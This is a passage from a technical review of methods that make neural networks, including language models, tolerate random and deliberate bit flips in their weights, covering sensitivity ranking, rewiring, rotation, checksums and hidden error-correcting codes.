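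For two complete networks and 20 pictures, the estimate was within 0.7% and 1.6% of the accuracy found by circuit simulation. Getting this close required knowing how much of the chip each network used. When Tyagi and colleagues assumed full use, the errors rose to 4.3% and 6.4%.

They added the estimate to a search for networks that recognise human actions from video and body poses. Uniform sampling nearly doubled the search time, while importance sampling added 25.5% (the hours are given only in a chart). The four best networks from this search were on average 9% more accurate under faults than the four best from a search that treated all faults in weights and activations as equally likely.

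The method carries over to another chip if the designer recalculates the probabilities. It would help less with flips in stored weights, because every bit there has about the same chance of flipping and the method could exploit only the difference between harmful and harmless bits. It also estimates an average, so it does not solve the problem of rare collapses.

### Ranking the bits

A tester who wants to find the worst failures can start with the bits most likely to cause them. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that ranks every bit of a trained network's weights by its expected sensitivity.

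The ranking relies on the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the network's error changes as its weights change. If the error curves steeply around a weight's value, even a small change to that weight does harm. For n weights, the table has n² entries, or about 137 trillion for the 11.7 million weights of ResNet-18. FKeras calculates only the few directions in which the error curves most, which takes time proportional to n, and scores each weight by how much it contributes to them. It then lists all the sign bits in order of their weights' scores, then all the next-highest bits, and so on.

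Weng and colleagues tested it on three versions of a two-layer network for compressing measurements on a chip at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where the radiation is about a thousand times as strong as in space. They flipped every bit in each version, one at a time, and measured the error on 20,000 inputs after each flip. The medium version has 12,720 bits, so testing it took 254 million runs. A fourth network, for CIFAR-10, took 3.8 billion runs, and the same test on ResNet-18 with 10,000 pictures would take 935 billion.

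Across all bits, the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.50 to 0.68 for the four networks. But listing the bits by position, from highest to lowest, gave 0.46 to 0.68 without any calculation. The Hessian mainly helps to rank bits in the same position. For the sign bits of the largest compression network, the Hessian ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.35 for listing the bits in storage order.

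To find the most sensitive 1% of bits in the medium network, a tester following this ranking has to flip about 18% of all bits. An earlier method, BinFI, assumes that if one bit of a number is sensitive, all higher bits are too. It required flipping about 41% of all bits and missed 676 of the 8,080 sensitive ones.

These tests flipped one bit at a time, but a bit on the chip flips every 15 seconds and the chip reloads its weights only every four hours, so 960 flips accumulate between reloads. Weng and colleagues therefore flipped 960 random bits at once and repeated this 14,000 times. When they protected every bit that had proved sensitive on its own, no errors remained, which by the rule above puts the failure rate below about 0.02%. This supports using single-flip tests to predict the effect of multiple flips, at least for this network, although the protection covered 63.5% of all bits.

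The proportion of sensitive bits was 100% in the smallest compression network, 63.5% in the medium one and 6.5% in the largest, which was also the most accurate. The largest network also had the fewest sensitive bits in absolute terms, about 4,000 compared with 10,240 in the smallest. The networks also differ in their number formats and layer types, so size alone may not be the cause.

FKeras reduces the number of fault tests but not the amount of training, because the Hessian describes a particular set of trained weights. It is also unlikely to work as well for floating-point weights, because the Hessian predicts the effect of small changes and an exponent flip can multiply a weight by 2^128. A tester who flips the worst bits first must correct the average result, as in importance sampling, to estimate accuracy under random faults. Weng and colleagues give no running times, so the time saved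 is unknown.

### Recent work and language models

Fault-aware searches remain rare, and one way to reduce the computation new ones need is to reuse earlier training results. Bessalah and colleagues trained all 15,625 architectures in their 2025 benchmark, so anyone testing a new search method on it can look up the accuracies instead of training the networks. This works only for the architectures and noise that the benchmark covers.

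Another option is to skip the search and improve the training of one fixed structure. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) reports that ResNet-18 with 4-bit weights tolerated up to 20% of stuck bits on ImageNet. A stuck bit halves the number of values a weight can take, and the method moves each weight to the nearest value still available. The manufacturer must therefore know which bits are stuck on each chip. Ye and colleagues object that diagnosing and retraining for every device is too expensive for mass production. The work would grow with the number of chips instead of the number of candidate structures.

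For language models, training takes far more computation than fault testing. These models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a fairly small model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about as much computation as running it on 60 billion tokens. Testing it on 100,000 tokens for each of 3,000 fault patterns at each of five fault rates means running it on 1.5 billion tokens, only 2.5% as many. Reducing the computation for fault tests would therefore hardly reduce the total for a search.

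A modern GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second would need roughly 83 hours to train this model. Training a thousand candidates would take about 83,000 GPU-hours, more than the search for NASNet-A. A model with 70 times as many weights, trained on 70 times as much text, needs 4,900 times the computation, or about 400,000 GPU-hours for a single candidate. That is about ten times the 40,000 GPU-hours used in a study of language models trained under faults, described later.

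A designer could search among small models and enlarge the best one, as Schorn and colleagues did with their image network. But that one success doesn't show that the most fault-tolerant small language model would remain so when enlarged. Changing an already trained model avoids this problem because the designer doesn't need a new training run for each candidate.

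## Moving work from critical weights to idle ones

Forget and Rewire (Nazari et al., 2024) modifies a trained network. It finds the weights whose corruption would do the most damage and copies them into slots the network hardly uses, so that the copies share the work. The method requires no retraining, only a long computation before deployment.

Nazari and colleagues designed it for transformers, which do most of their calculation in linear layers. In a linear layer, every neuron receives all the activations of the previous layer, each through its own weight. The idle slots are the weights that have almost no effect because the activations passing through them are nearly always close to zero.

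To find out where transformers are vulnerable, the team flipped single bits in 100 random parameters from each layer of RoBERTa-large, a language model. The most vulnerable parameters were in the two linear layers near the end of each repeated block. The normalisation layers showed no vulnerability, although a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a weakness that affects 1% of the parameters.

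### The rewiring loop

The program first runs the network on a batch of sample inputs and calculates each weight's gradient, which measures how fast the network's error changes as that weight changes. The gradient is the product of the activation that the weight multiplies and the effect of the receiving neuron's total input on the error. All weights into the same neuron share the second factor, so the one with the largest activation has the largest gradient.

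The program then picks the weight with the largest gradient and looks for a neuron in the same layer whose activation stayed close to zero throughout the batch. It disconnects this idle neuron from the neuron that uses the critical weight (the "forget" step) and overwrites the weight on that connection with a copy of the critical one. In the "rewire" step, it halves the critical activation and sends one half through the original weight and the other through the copy. It then recalculates the gradients and repeats the process. The loop ends when the network withstands enough simulated flips or when its accuracy begins to fall.

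Take a neuron with inputs 4, 0 and 3 and weights 0.5, −0.25 and 0.25. The second slot is idle, so the program copies the first weight into it. In the table, δ is an error in the weight stored in that slot.

| Slot | Input × weight before | Effect of an error δ | Input × weight after | Effect of an error δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 4 × 0.5 | 4δ | 2 × 0.5 | 2δ |
| second | 0 × −0.25 | none | 2 × 0.5 | 2δ |
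| third | 3 × 0.25 | 3δ | 3 × 0.25 | 3δ |
| total | 2.75 | | 2.75 | |

The neuron still computes the same total, but its third weight is now the most sensitive. A designer can also spread a critical weight over several idle slots. With k copies, each receives 1/k of the activation, so an error in one copy has 1/k of the effect it would have had in the original weight.

### Smaller errors, but more of them

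For a single weight w with activation x, rewiring replaces w·x with

w·(x/2) + w·(x/2).

An error δ in one copy now moves the total by δx/2 instead of δx. But there are two copies for a random fault to hit. If each stored weight suffers an error δ with a small probability q, the expected absolute error is

2 × q × |δx|/2 = q × |δx|,

the same as before. The expected squared error is

2 × q × (δx/2)² = q × (δx)²/2,

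which is half of what it was. With k copies, it falls to 1/k of its original value, while the expected absolute error still doesn't change.

Whether this helps depends on how large an error the network can tolerate. Suppose a fault in the original weight shifts the total by 4, and each stored weight has a 1% chance of such a fault. If the network tolerates a shift of up to 3, the original fails 1% of the time, while the rewired pair fails only when faults hit both copies, 0.01% of the time. If the network tolerates a shift of only 1, a fault in either copy causes a failure, so rewiring raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%.

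The rise occurs because a fault in the idle slot had no effect before the rewiring, when the slot's input was zero, but now it does. In the example neuron, the number of slots where a fault can change the total rises from two to three. The expected squared error of the total is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs, which falls from 16 + 0 + 9 = 25 to 4 + 4 + 9 = 17. The error therefore falls by about a third, rather than by half as it does for the critical weight alone, because the third weight has no copy.

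Halving also does not help when a flipped exponent bit has multiplied a floating-point weight by 2^128, because a designer would need about 2^128 copies to reduce the error to the size of the original weight. Splitting is useful only with a number format that limits the size of the error, such as 8-bit integers.

Nazari and colleagues argue that rewiring also protects against random flips, but all their published flip counts are for flips chosen by an attack program. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested rewiring under random faults to compare it with their own method. They used language models with 8-bit weights and measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They flipped each weight bit with a probability of three in ten thousand and counted a perplexity above 100 as a failure.

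In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, 34 of 1,000 random fault patterns caused a failure without protection. None did after rewiring, and the worst perplexity fell from about 32,500 to 11.4. In the other three models, only one or two patterns in 1,000 caused a failure even without protection, so seeing none after rewiring is weak evidence that rewiring helped. But their worst perplexities also fell, for example from 934 to 9.2 in Llama-2-7B.

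This matches the arithmetic, since splitting mainly reduces the rare large errors. Liu and Chen rewired only 0.05% of the connections, a far smaller share than in the original tests, so the collapses in Qwen2.5-7B must have come mostly from a few critical weights.

### Resistance to chosen flips

For the main tests, Nazari and colleagues trained three small vision transformers, with between 3.2 and 19.1 million weights, to classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). They rewired 10% of the parameters in each layer and counted how many deliberately chosen bit flips it took to reduce accuracy by 10 percentage points.

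They also tested 20% dropout and 20% pruning, which removes the least important parts of a network after training. The table gives the average number of flips and the standard deviation.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 13 ± 4 | 15 ± 7 | 19 ± 5 |
| dropout | 13 ± 5 | 16 ± 5 | 20 ± 4 |
| dropout and pruning | 11 ± 2 | 14 ± 4 | 17 ± 3 |
| rewired | 46 ± 11 | 51 ± 8 | 58 ± 6 |
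| rewired, with dropout | 47 ± 10 | 53 ± 13 | 61 ± 9 |
| rewired, with dropout and pruning | 39 ± 6 | 48 ± 9 | 56 ± 8 |

Rewiring multiplied the required number of flips by 3.1 to 3.5. Dropout raised it by 4% on average, or at most one flip, which is well within random variation. Networks with both dropout and pruning needed 11% fewer flips than ordinary ones. Nazari and colleagues explain that pruning makes the critical weights easier to find. Pruning can also remove the idle slots that rewiring needs, although the pruned networks still benefited from rewiring.

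The result for dropout seems to contradict earlier studies, in which dropout reduced the harm from crashed neurons and drifting weights. The faults in those studies were random, whereas an attacker selects the weights whose loss would harm the network most. Dropping connections during training may still help against random faults, and later experiments with language models test this.

Rewiring more weights in each layer protected more of the attacked weights than rewiring additional layers did. Nazari and colleagues infer that most critical weights lie in the last few layers. Rakin and colleagues found the opposite in VGG16. The difference may be due to the shortcuts between layers in transformers.

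### Hiding a weight and reducing its effect

According to Nazari and colleagues, rewiring forces an attacker to make more flips because it reduces the effect of each flip and hides the critical weights by lowering their gradients. The hiding works only while the attacker doesn't know which weights are copies of each other.

They therefore tested attackers with different knowledge. A basic attacker knows nothing about the rewiring and plans the flips on a similar, unprotected network. An expert knows the network is rewired and can calculate gradients on it, but doesn't have the table that lists the copies. An oracle has that table too.

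In one series of tests, the attacks continued until accuracy had fallen by about 27 to 36 percentage points.

| Network | Basic attacker, before and after rewiring | Expert, before and after rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 75 → 282 | 38 → 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 112 → 371 | 86 → 210 |
| CIFAR-100 | 108 → 562 | 89 → 370 |

The number of flips rose by a factor of 3.3 to 5.2 for the basic attacker and 2.4 to 4.2 for the expert. For an informed attacker, it rose by a factor of only 1.68, in a separate test that stopped once accuracy had fallen by 10 points.

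The informed attacker's result best measures how much the rewiring itself reduces the effect of flips, because nothing is hidden from this attacker. The expert's larger numbers suggest that hiding adds some protection, but the tests used different losses of accuracy, so they do not show exactly how much.

A gradient search correctly estimates the harm from corrupting any single copy. Each copy receives half the activation, so its gradient is half as large, and corrupting it alone does half as much harm. But the search can miss that corrupting both copies does the original damage. If it evaluates one flip at a time, it may select a third weight that matters more than either copy but less than both together.

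The basic attacker's result is harder to interpret. This attacker plans the flips without using the protected network, so the lower gradients there cannot mislead the search. The planned flips are less effective because the network has changed. Nazari and colleagues also report that basic attackers need up to four times as many flips for a 10-point loss, but the comparison is with an informed attacker on an unprotected network. In the other series, the basic attacker needed about twice as many flips as the expert on the MNIST network even before the rewiring. Part of the fourfold increase may therefore come from the attacker's lack of gradients.

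As further evidence of hiding, Nazari and colleagues report that rewiring "conceals" 92% of the weights that the basic attacker targets, 83% of the expert's targets and 77% of the informed attacker's. These figures are the share of targeted weights that the defender had rewired. They show that the defender and the attacker identify many of the same weights as critical, which is unsurprising because both use gradients, but not that the attacker fails to find them.

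A factor of 1.68 is small, even as a measure of reduced effect. It comes from a network with 15% of the parameters in each layer rewired and a "division factor" of 5. Nazari and colleagues use this term in two ways. When they explain the method, it is the number by which the activation is divided, so a factor of 2 means two copies. In the attack tests, it is the number of idle slots used for each critical weight, so a factor of 5 means six copies, including the original. If every useful target had six copies, an informed attacker would need about six times as many flips. The much lower factor of 1.68 suggests that the attacker can do similar damage through weights without copies.

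The number of idle slots limits how many weights can be copied. According to Nazari and colleagues, pruning can usually remove 10 to 15% of the neurons in a linear layer without reducing accuracy. If 15% of the slots are idle, the designer can protect 15% of the weights with one copy each, but only 3% with five copies each.

Tests on language models are consistent with this. Liu and Chen took three bits that each ruined a model when flipped, and calculated how many flips an attacker who knew the table would need to reproduce the same error after rewiring. With five idle slots per critical weight, the attacker would need six flips for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, one for each copy. For the small model OPT-125M, a single flip was still enough, presumably because the program had not selected that weight for rewiring.

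Liu and Chen also ran a gradient search without access to the table. In eight unprotected language models, perplexity exceeded 100 after 2 to 18 chosen flips. Rewiring raised the number of flips needed in six of the models, but all eight failed within 46 flips. The original rewiring rate might have protected them better, since it was at least 200 times as high. They chose the lower rate to limit the loss of accuracy and the extra computation.

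### Accuracy and the choice of sample inputs

Rewiring would leave the network's answers unchanged if the idle neurons were always exactly zero, but the program has only checked that they were close to zero on its sample. If the second input in the earlier example rose from 0 to 3 for an unusual picture, the original neuron would add 3 × −0.25 = −0.75 to its total. The rewired neuron no longer receives this input, so its total would be 0.75 too high.

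Accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10, 1.35 on CIFAR-100 and 1.97 on ImageNet, where the team used a larger vision transformer with 87 million weights. A language model with 334 million weights lost 1.82 points. More copies and a higher rewiring rate both reduced accuracy further. The 1.68-fold protection against an informed attacker therefore reduces accuracy by more than the 1.83 points Nazari and colleagues give as the matching loss, because that figure is for a network with only 10% of its parameters rewired instead of 15%.

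The choice of sample inputs affects both protection and accuracy. If the sample contains only some of the classes, the program finds the weights that matter for those classes and may treat neurons needed for other classes as idle. A more varied sample reduced the loss of accuracy. Nazari and colleagues caution that this variety may not improve resistance to general attacks and could weaken the defence against attacks on a single class, presumably because fewer of the copies then go to the weights that class depends on.

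Rewiring that protects a network against bit flips can make it easier to fool with altered pictures. Nazari and colleagues took 100 random pictures and changed each one in small steps until the network misclassified it. At low rewiring rates, the networks withstood slightly more steps than before rewiring, but as the rate rose, they withstood fewer. The team suggests that the extra connections may help small changes spread through the network. The effect was weaker in the larger networks, but the largest had only 19.1 million weights.

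The table of copies is also stored data, and a fault in it could send an activation to the wrong slot. Nazari and colleagues assume that a device keeps the table in secure on-chip memory, and Liu and Chen also left it out of their fault tests, so the measured protection covers faults in the weights but not in the table.

### Computing time before and during use

The search for critical weights and idle slots took from 9 to 237 hours, depending on the network.

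| Network | Weights | Offline computation | Increase in model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST transformer | 3.2 million | 9 hours | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 transformer | 9.6 million | 22 hours | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100 transformer | 19.1 million | 65 hours | 5.1% |
| ImageNet transformer | 87 million | 184 hours | 9.3% |
| language model | 334 million | 237 hours | 8.9% |

The search takes so long because the program recalculates the gradients after every step and simulates attacks to check its progress. For the smallest network, it takes far longer than training would. The MNIST transformer divides each picture into 16 pieces and uses each weight about once per piece, so one run takes about 100 million operations. By the earlier rule that a training step takes as much computation as three runs, 100 rounds on 60,000 pictures would take about 1.8 × 10^15 operations. A GPU performing 10 trillion operations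 per second could finish in about three minutes. At a hundredth of that speed, training would still take only about five hours, compared with nine for the rewiring.

Avoiding retraining is more valuable for large models, which take much longer to train, and for organisations that don't have the original training data. The search needs only a sample of inputs, but nobody has shown how long it would take at the original rewiring rate for a model with billions of weights.

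Rewiring also slows the network down every time it runs. A linear layer is normally a single matrix multiplication, for which software libraries have highly optimised routines. The rewired layer has to divide some activations and send them to different slots, which Nazari and colleagues did in ordinary Python code. They reported that running time rose by up to 4.5% with 15% of the parameters rewired, and by 4 to 6% on a small Jetson Nano computer.

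In *FaRAccel*, Nazari, Latibari and colleagues (2025) later reported a larger slowdown, most of which they avoided by building a version of the linear layer for an FPGA. They tested the same three designs of small vision transformer, again with 15% rewiring. With each activation divided by three, the software version took 7% longer than an ordinary network on MNIST, 11% longer on CIFAR-10 and 15% longer on CIFAR-100. With the FPGA version, the extra time was at most 1%.

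The circuit implements rewiring by choosing between stored weights. For each output, a small table lists which multipliers use the ordinary weight, which use a scaled copy and which use zero. The program stores the copies already divided by two or three, so the chip does not have to divide while the network runs. Setting up these choices adds one clock cycle for each of the 32 rows in a block. An ordinary block takes 1,036 cycles, so this adds 3.1%, close to the 3% measured for the matrix multiplication alone. In software, the same operation took 61% longer than normal.

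Nazari and colleagues describe the result as a 10- to 15-fold improvement. This is true of the overhead, which fell from 15% to 1% on CIFAR-100, but the total running time fell by only about 12%, from 1.15 to 1.01 times the normal time. They also claim to save energy but give no measurements of it. The long offline search is still necessary. The prototype already uses 216 of the chip's 220 arithmetic blocks, so a larger version would need a larger chip.

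The attack tests were not repeated on the FPGA, and storing a halved weight is not always equivalent to halving the activation. The two give the same result without faults, and the same error for most flips in the chip's 16-bit floating-point numbers, because a sign or exponent flip changes a halved weight by half as much. But in an 8-bit integer format with a fixed step, a flipped sign bit always changes the weight by 128 steps. If the full activation multiplies this error, halving the weight provides no protection. A designer who adapts the circuit to 8-bit weights would have to halve the activation or the step size instead.

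The slowdown was much worse for language models on a GPU. Liu and Chen wrote their own GPU version of the rewired layer and ran it on four models. With 0.05% of the connections rewired, processing the prompt took 2.5 times as long as normal for the smallest model and 8.6 times as long for the largest, and producing each new token took 1.5 to 3.2 times as long. They warn that these results describe their implementation and are not a repetition of the original measurements, which came from much smaller networks on other hardware. Nazari and colleagues had written in 2024 that models with billions of weights would need an optimised version.

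## Spreading or guarding the critical weights of language models

Rotated Robustness, which Liu and Chen compared with rewiring, spreads the effect of a critical activation over many weights in a layer. The opposite approach is to leave that effect concentrated and protect the most important weights, for example with an error-correcting code. Both approaches are possible because the most dangerous faults in a language model involve only a tiny share of its bits.

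### Rare collapses

OPT-125M is a small language model with about 85 million weights in its linear layers. Liu and Chen stored these weights as 8-bit integers and flipped each bit with a probability of three in ten thousand, or about 204,000 flips per trial. Perplexity was about 25 without faults, but it rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst one. It stayed below 100 in the other 474 trials, which had about as many flips.

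They looked for the cause with a binary search, which undoes half of the flips, checks whether the model still collapses, and continues with the half that contains the cause. If one flip is responsible, about 18 halvings are enough to find it among 204,000. Each collapse they traced this way came from a single bit. They then flipped only one sign bit in each of three models. Perplexity rose from 25 to 2,480 in OPT-125M, from 5.2 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B and from 6.1 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B.

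The collapse rate gives a rough idea of how many such bits a model contains. If any one of K critical bits is enough to ruin the model, and each flips with probability p, a trial ends in collapse with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.0003 and a collapse rate of 5.2%, K is about 180 critical bits out of 680 million. The 34 failures in 1,000 trials of Qwen2.5-7B imply about 115 critical bits out of 52 billion. These are only estimates, because some collapses may need several flips together.

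Large models can still collapse, because a critical bit is just as likely to flip in a large model as in a small one. Additional weights, like additional neurons, help only if the computation is spread across them.

### Outsized activations

In many language models, a few of the activations entering a layer are far larger than the rest. Liu and Chen found a layer in OPT-125M where most activations lay between −0.2 and 0.2, but one input channel (a fixed position in the list of inputs) reached about 6. Two of the worst collapses came from errors in different bits of weights on this channel.

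The activation multiplies the weight's error, so a flipped sign bit, which changes the weight by 128 steps, moves the neuron's total by about 26 steps if the activation is 0.2 and by 768 if it is 6. When the channel's activation is large for every token, the flip disturbs the whole text.

A "super weight" is a single weight whose removal ruins a language model. The weights that Liu and Chen traced are not necessarily super weights. Their correct values may be ordinary, because the damage comes from the activation that multiplies the error.

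All three of the bits they flipped individually belong to channels that rank first or second in their layer by largest activation, out of 768 to 4,096 channels. But these cases were picked because they were severe, so they cannot show that all collapses have this cause. A large activation is also not enough by itself to cause a collapse. In the affected layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the channel with the largest activation has more than 17,000 weights, and an average of at least five of their sign bits flip per trial. Yet 966 of 1,000 trials stayed below a perplexity of 100, so the effect must also depend on which neuron receives the error.

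### Sharing a large activation by rotation

A linear layer multiplies its list of activations, x, by a table of weights, W. Rotated Robustness inserts a rotation R, which mixes the activations without changing the overall length of the list (the square root of the sum of their squares). Swapping the rows and columns of R gives Rᵀ, which undoes the rotation, so RᵀR changes nothing and

Wx = W(RᵀR)x = (WRᵀ)(Rx).

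The designer stores WRᵀ instead of W, and the computer rotates the activations each time the model runs.

Take a neuron with inputs 6 and 0.2 and weights 0.5 and −0.25. Let R replace any two numbers with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. (Strictly, this is a reflection, but the same equation holds.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 6 and 0.2 | 4.38 and 4.10 |
| Weights | 0.5 and −0.25 | 0.18 and 0.53 |
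| Neuron's total | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Effect of an error δ in the first weight | 6δ | 4.38δ |
| Effect of an error δ in the second weight | 0.2δ | 4.10δ |

Rotation reduces the largest possible effect from 6δ to 4.38δ but makes the second weight about 20 times as sensitive, so it replaces a rare large error with smaller, more frequent ones. Because the squared inputs add up to 36.04 in both cases, the expected squared error from random faults doesn't change if the quantisation step stays the same.

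Rotation helps more when a layer has more inputs, because spreading one activation evenly over n coordinates leaves 1/√n of it in each. The largest activation in the affected layer of Qwen2.5-7B was 141, and spreading it over all 3,584 coordinates leaves about 2.4 in each. Copying a weight into k idle slots reduces the activation more than rotating over k coordinates, leaving 1/k of it in each slot, but rotation doesn't need idle slots.

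The method has four steps:

1. The program runs the model on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens and records the largest activation in each channel.
2. It ranks the channels and decides how widely to spread each one. One round of mixing spreads an activation over two coordinates, a second round over four, and d rounds over 2^d. Channels with the largest activations go through every round and the others through fewer, which saves computation.
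3. It applies the matching rotation to the weights and then quantises them to 8 bits.
4. While the model runs, the computer rotates the activations before each protected layer.

The equation guarantees identical output only in exact arithmetic. Rounding the rotated weights gives slightly different results from rounding the original ones. Liu and Chen also point out that shares of several activations can add up in the same coordinate, so for some inputs the largest activation doesn't shrink.

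### How well rotation works

Liu and Chen ran the same 1,000 random-fault trials with rotation as with rewiring. The table shows the highest perplexity in any trial. QuaRot is an earlier rotation method that other researchers developed to make low-precision models more accurate. It does not rank the channels.

| Model | Unprotected | Rewired | QuaRot | Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 226 | 30.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
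| Llama-3.2-1B | 153 | 20.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 934 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32,500 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Neither rotation method failed in 1,000 trials, which can only rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. Since QuaRot did equally well, the protection against random faults comes from rotation in general, and ranking the channels adds no measurable protection. A designer who uses QuaRot for accuracy also gets this protection.

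Ranking mattered more when the flips were chosen deliberately. With QuaRot, the three smallest models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 40, 43 and 80 flips. With Rotated Robustness, two of them lasted 79 and 99 flips, and the third was still below 100 when the test ended at 100 flips. The other five models survived all 100 flips with either method. Unprotected models failed after 2 to 18 flips.

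Liu and Chen also calculated how many bits an attacker who knows the rotation would have to flip to recreate one of the original single-bit errors. The attacker would need 1,906 flips for OPT-125M and 12,197 for Llama-2-7B. These numbers overstate the protection, because OPT-125M collapsed after 79 flips when the attacker was free to cause a different error. Liu and Chen warn that the count is not a lower bound for all attacks.

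The rotation in Rotated Robustness slowed prompt processing on a modern GPU by 5 to 14% and the generation of each further token by 0.5 to 10%. QuaRot slowed these stages by 14 to 68% and 4 to 15%, respectively. Rotated Robustness needed less than 0.6% extra storage.

The tests covered only 8-bit weights in linear layers, not the embeddings, normalisation parameters, quantisation scales or stored description of the rotation. Like rewiring, rotation would give little protection against bit flips in the exponents of floating-point weights.

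### Which layers, bits and tasks are most sensitive

To guard only part of a model, a designer has to know where faults do the most harm. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected one bit flip at a time into three language models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. They ran the models on 13 tasks in 16-bit floating point and corrupted either a stored weight or a newly calculated activation.

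The effect of a fault depended most on which bit flipped. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the smallest model was 84.0% accurate without faults. Flipping the top exponent bit of an activation reduced this to 62.8%, while accuracy stayed above 80% for every other bit. Huang and colleagues found that quantised integers recovered best, followed by the standard 16-bit format, the 32-bit format and bfloat16. Bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as the 32-bit format, so flipping its top exponent bit is just as severe, but a random flip is twice as likely to hit that bit because each number has only 16 bits.

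Differences between layers were smaller. In the same model, faults in the last three blocks reduced accuracy on science questions to about 80.3%, compared with 81.3 to 82.2% for faults in earlier blocks. Huang and colleagues explain that later layers can partly correct an early error. Yet the three critical weights that Liu and Chen verified were all near the start of their models, so guarding only the last layers would miss them. The results are compatible because Huang and colleagues corrupted activations in every block, while Liu and Chen traced flips in weights that happened to be multiplied by unusually large activations.

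The down-projection, a linear layer that combines many activations into a shorter list, was the most sensitive part of the last block. Faults there reduced accuracy on BoolQ from 82–85% to 72–77%. The layer that expands the list was the most tolerant. Huang and colleagues conclude that reducing the number of activations concentrates errors, but they compared only a few layer types, so other differences between the layers could also be responsible.

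The effect of a fault also depended on the task. In a multiple-choice question, the first token usually determines the answer, so later faults hardly matter, but a computer program or a mathematical solution can go wrong at many points. On a set of programming problems, the models averaged 42.4% without faults, 40.2% when a calculation fault occurred during prompt processing, and 38.2% when a weight fault occurred at that stage. A calculation fault affects only one step unless it changes what the model stores or outputs, whereas a weight fault affects every later step too.

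Faults do more harm at some steps than at others. In one mathematics problem, faults at most of the tested steps had almost no effect, but faults at two lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that these two steps produce tokens that later reasoning depends on, such as numbers.

A model's architecture can reduce the effect of some weight faults. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. A weight fault during prompt processing lowered such a model's accuracy on the science questions by 0.7 points, about half as much as in a smaller ordinary model. In these tests, the model used only 20 to 30% of its experts, so many faults hit unused weights. The part that selects the experts was highly sensitive to faults, but it contains less than 0.1% of the parameters.

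Persistent weight faults are a greater problem for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, often by operating other software. A flipped weight remains until the computer reloads the model. If it causes errors in 1% of steps, and those errors are independent and uncorrected, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Errors can also affect an agent's actions. Liu and Chen cite an attack called Flip-Agent that changed both what agents wrote and how they used their tools.

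### Guarding calculations and exponent bits

Huang and colleagues propose checksums for the layers that keep or reduce the number of activations. Such a layer computes Y = AW, where each row of the matrix A holds one token's activations and W holds the layer's weights. Adding up the rows of Y must give the same result as adding up the rows of A and then multiplying by W, so a mismatch reveals an error. Checking only these layers avoided 80 to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults, while covering about 31% of the matrix multiplication.

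This check detects errors in the calculation but not in the stored weights. If a bit of W has already flipped, both sides use the same wrong W and still match. Finding such an error requires a checksum of W recorded before the flip. The second proposal, producing the first token twice and comparing the results, caught 82% of harmful calculation faults and lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.4%. It has the same weakness, because a permanently flipped weight can produce the same wrong token twice.

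FlipGuard protects the exponent bits of floating-point numbers, where errors do the most damage. In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) combined this protection with additional training that teaches the model to correct errors. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, BERT lost 9.27 points less accuracy than it did without protection. GPT-2's perplexity under faults improved by 36.35 points. These results don't separate the effect of the exponent protection from that of the training, and both models are small and old by current standards.

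The memory needed to protect exponents depends on how many of their bits are copied. Keeping three copies of all five exponent bits in a 16-bit weight adds ten bits, or 62.5%. Doing the same for only the top exponent bit adds two bits, or 12.5%. If every weight is smaller than 2 in magnitude, the top bit needs no extra copies, because the computer can reset it to 0 whenever it reads a weight.

### Hiding the repair data in less important weights

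An error-correcting code adds bits, called parity, that normally need extra memory. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) avoid this by storing the parity in the low bits of less sensitive weights, which they call carriers.

The program first injects faults into one layer at a time and ranks the layers by how much accuracy falls. It then protects only the highest bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers. The version for language models takes the top four bits of 12 weights, 48 bits in all, and calculates 88 parity bits for them. This code can repair up to 12 flipped bits in each group. It doesn't repair flips in the lower four bits, but each of these changes a weight by at most eight steps.

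The program uses a secret key to choose where to hide the parity and which weights to group together. The key scatters neighbouring weights over many groups. If they shared a group, an attacker could exceed the limit of 12 by concentrating flips on a few important weights.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the layers containing the most damaging 1% of weights make up 24.8% of the network. Protecting these layers kept accuracy at 95.0% at a bit-error rate of 6%. Also protecting the layers with the next most damaging 8% of weights doubled the amount of parity but brought no improvement.

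For language models, Rahaman and colleagues protected 40% of the weights. The table shows the perplexity of four of the protected models.

| Model | No faults | 3% of bits flipped | 6% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 61.1 | 1,909 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.72 | 7.72 | 7.72 | 7.74 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.19 | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.20 |

Unprotected models collapsed at every tested rate. The sharp rise for GPT-2 between 6% and 8% reflects its large number of protected groups. At the 8% rate, a group with intact parity has only about a 7 in 100,000 chance of having more than 12 flips, but GPT-2 has almost three million protected groups, so about 200 still fail.

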